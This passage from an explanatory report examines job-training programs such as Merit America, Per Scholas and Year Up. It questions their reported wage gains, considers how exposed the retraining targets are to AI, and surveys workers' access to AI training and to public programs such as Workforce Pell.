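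Merit America's averages also leave people out. According to the research memo Merit America (2023) released with the results, 80% of learners completed the program, and the professors had wage records from before and after the program for 69% of those who had finished at least three months earlier. The averages therefore cover about 55 of every 100 people who started. Someone with a new job has more reason to send in a pay stub than someone still looking. When a learner had several wage records from after the program, the professors also gave priority to the highest. But they mostly measured earlier pay over a full year, which avoids comparing the new salary with pay from one bad month.

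If the 55 learners gained the reported $24,000 and the other 45 gained nothing, the average gain would be $13,200. If 45% of that would have happened without the program, as at Per Scholas, the effect of Merit America's program would be about $7,300 a year. This is an illustration, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller. But it shows that the program could be very good and still have an effect less than a third the size of its headline figure.

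The organization's estimate of $1.4 billion in total added wages for more than 20,000 learners also looks generous. That is about $70,000 per learner, which would take more than three years to reach at an extra $21,000 a year. About four in five of those learners enrolled after 2022.

MDRC is running a randomized trial at Merit America, according to Social Finance's *Google Career Certificates Fund* (2023). Social Finance is a nonprofit that manages the $100 million fund from Google that finances many of Merit America's learners. Social Finance described Merit America's and Year Up's approaches as already vetted by randomized trials, but the published results are for Year Up, whose program is very different.

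MDRC has since reported early findings on people who enrolled between 2022 and 2025 at Merit America and two other providers. Social Finance's *Expanding Access to Tech Careers* summarizes them: many learners said the loan had been essential, those who reached the main part of the course made solid progress, and some then had trouble finding work. The findings don't yet include the program's effect on earnings.

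### Why some programs do better

Successful programs choose their students carefully. Per Scholas tested applicants' English and math and looked for people who could finish the course but couldn't easily find a good job without it. Year Up looked for motivated young adults whose other problems were manageable. The results may therefore not apply to all of the 86% who say they would enroll, many of whom Per Scholas would have turned away. The screening doesn't bias the trials, because researchers screened the treatment and control groups in the same way.

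Close links with employers also help. Employers advised Per Scholas on what to teach, and Year Up's students spent six months as interns, often at large companies. Employers paid 59% of Year Up's cost through fees for those interns, which suggests that they found the interns useful. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* also credits certificates that workers can take to other employers, and efforts to help women and people of color get into well-paid industries.

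Online programs may find it harder to build those links. MDRC's *Can a Remote Sectoral Training Model Foster Inclusive Economic Mobility?* noted that little was known about how well remote training works. Estimates of the share of people who finish an online course on their own range from under 4% to about 30%. Merit America's coaching may therefore well be worth paying for, even if it raises wages less than advertised.

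Trainees also have to pay their bills during the course. The first Per Scholas program took 30 to 35 hours a week. A cashier who gave up 20 hours of work a week at $15 an hour to attend would lose $4,500 over 15 weeks, even if the course was free. Year Up paid students $150 a week during training and $220 a week during the internship, which helps but is less than many people need to live on.

Merit America avoids most of this loss by holding its courses outside working hours. Its learners spend 10 to 15 hours a week for as little as 16 weeks, according to Merit America's *How It Works*. The shortest course therefore takes 160 to 240 hours, at most about half of what Per Scholas required. A single mother with a full-time job might manage it, but nobody has shown that the shorter course raises pay as much.

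The trials are also old, and AI may have changed the value of the training they tested. In its second trial, Per Scholas trained people between 2011 and 2013 for jobs such as help desk technician. Software can now answer many of the questions a help desk gets. Merit America teaches IT support, data analytics and user experience design, and designers of digital interfaces are among the workers most exposed to AI. A cashier who retrains for one of these jobs because she fears losing hers to AI may end up at greater risk.

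Jobs that are safer from AI often pay badly. A clerk who becomes a nursing assistant, for example, may earn no more than before. Skilled trades are an exception, since electricians typically earn more than $50,000 and much of their work is in awkward physical spaces. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, but it pays a wage from the start, which may be why on-the-job training appeals to people who can't afford to stop working.

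### Who gets AI training now

Few employers offer training in AI. In November 2025, the New York Fed added questions about such training to its Survey of Consumer Expectations. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (2026), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that 38% of employed people said the training was important to them, while 15.9% said their employer offered any.

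Workers without a college degree were among those least likely to have access to it, though the bank's economists didn't give figures by group. They did for the use of AI at work:

| Workers | Used AI at work in the past year |
|---|---|
| No college degree | 22.9% |
| College degree | 58.7% |
| Earn under $50,000 | 15.9% |
| Earn over $200,000 | 66.3% |

Low-paid workers may get less training partly because their jobs involve less AI. Among people who didn't think AI training was important, nearly half said they didn't expect to use AI in their job, which is a reasonable expectation for a dishwasher. That answer is also consistent with the low demand for training in digital and AI skills in the HarrisX survey.

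The economists also asked workers without access to AI training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that offered it. The average answer was 11.4%, or $3,420 for someone earning $30,000. But 61% wouldn't give up anything, so the average came entirely from high answers among the other 39%. People without a degree would give up a larger share than graduates would. The question covered only AI training, but the answers suggest how much HarrisX's 86% may depend on the word "free".

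Access to training may be getting worse. Reese (2026), in *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees*, reported for JFF that 36% of workers in late 2025 had the training and resources they needed to use AI at work, down from 45% a year earlier. In the same survey, 31% of workers without a four-year degree had received AI training at work, compared with 37% of all workers. Those shares are about twice the New York Fed's 15.9%, perhaps because some JFF respondents counted informal help or training that had already ended.

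### Public programs in late 2026

Axios reported that the US had no large federally funded program to train workers in AI when HarrisX published its survey in January 2026, although President Trump's AI action plan encouraged retraining. Some states offered AI training through grants and partnerships with companies.

The main federal change since then is Workforce Pell. Pell grants, which don't have to be repaid, help people with low and moderate incomes pay for college. Until July 2026, courses shorter than 15 weeks generally didn't qualify. The new grants cover courses of 8 to 14 weeks if the state approves them and enough students finish and find jobs. In August, colleges around the country were still seeking approval, according to an Associated Press story carried by Spotlight PA (2026).

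The story describes Sydney Webb, a 26-year-old bartender in North Carolina who took an eight-week course to become a nursing assistant. She paid a $255 registration fee and also paid for a background check, scrubs, a stethoscope, special shoes and a state exam. She worked half her usual hours during the course. A bartender who usually makes $600 a week would lose $2,400 over eight weeks at half pay, more than nine times the fee. A grant that covered only the fee would leave her with nearly all of the expense.

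Someone who loses a job to AI can also ask a local job center about training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, but funds are limited and not everyone who qualifies gets a place. The federal government has no general wage insurance program. A program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over, but Congress let it lapse in 2022.

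Tennessee and Michigan cover community college tuition for many adults who don't have a degree. In a report for the Milken Institute, Smith used both states' experience to examine the costs and benefits of a national program.
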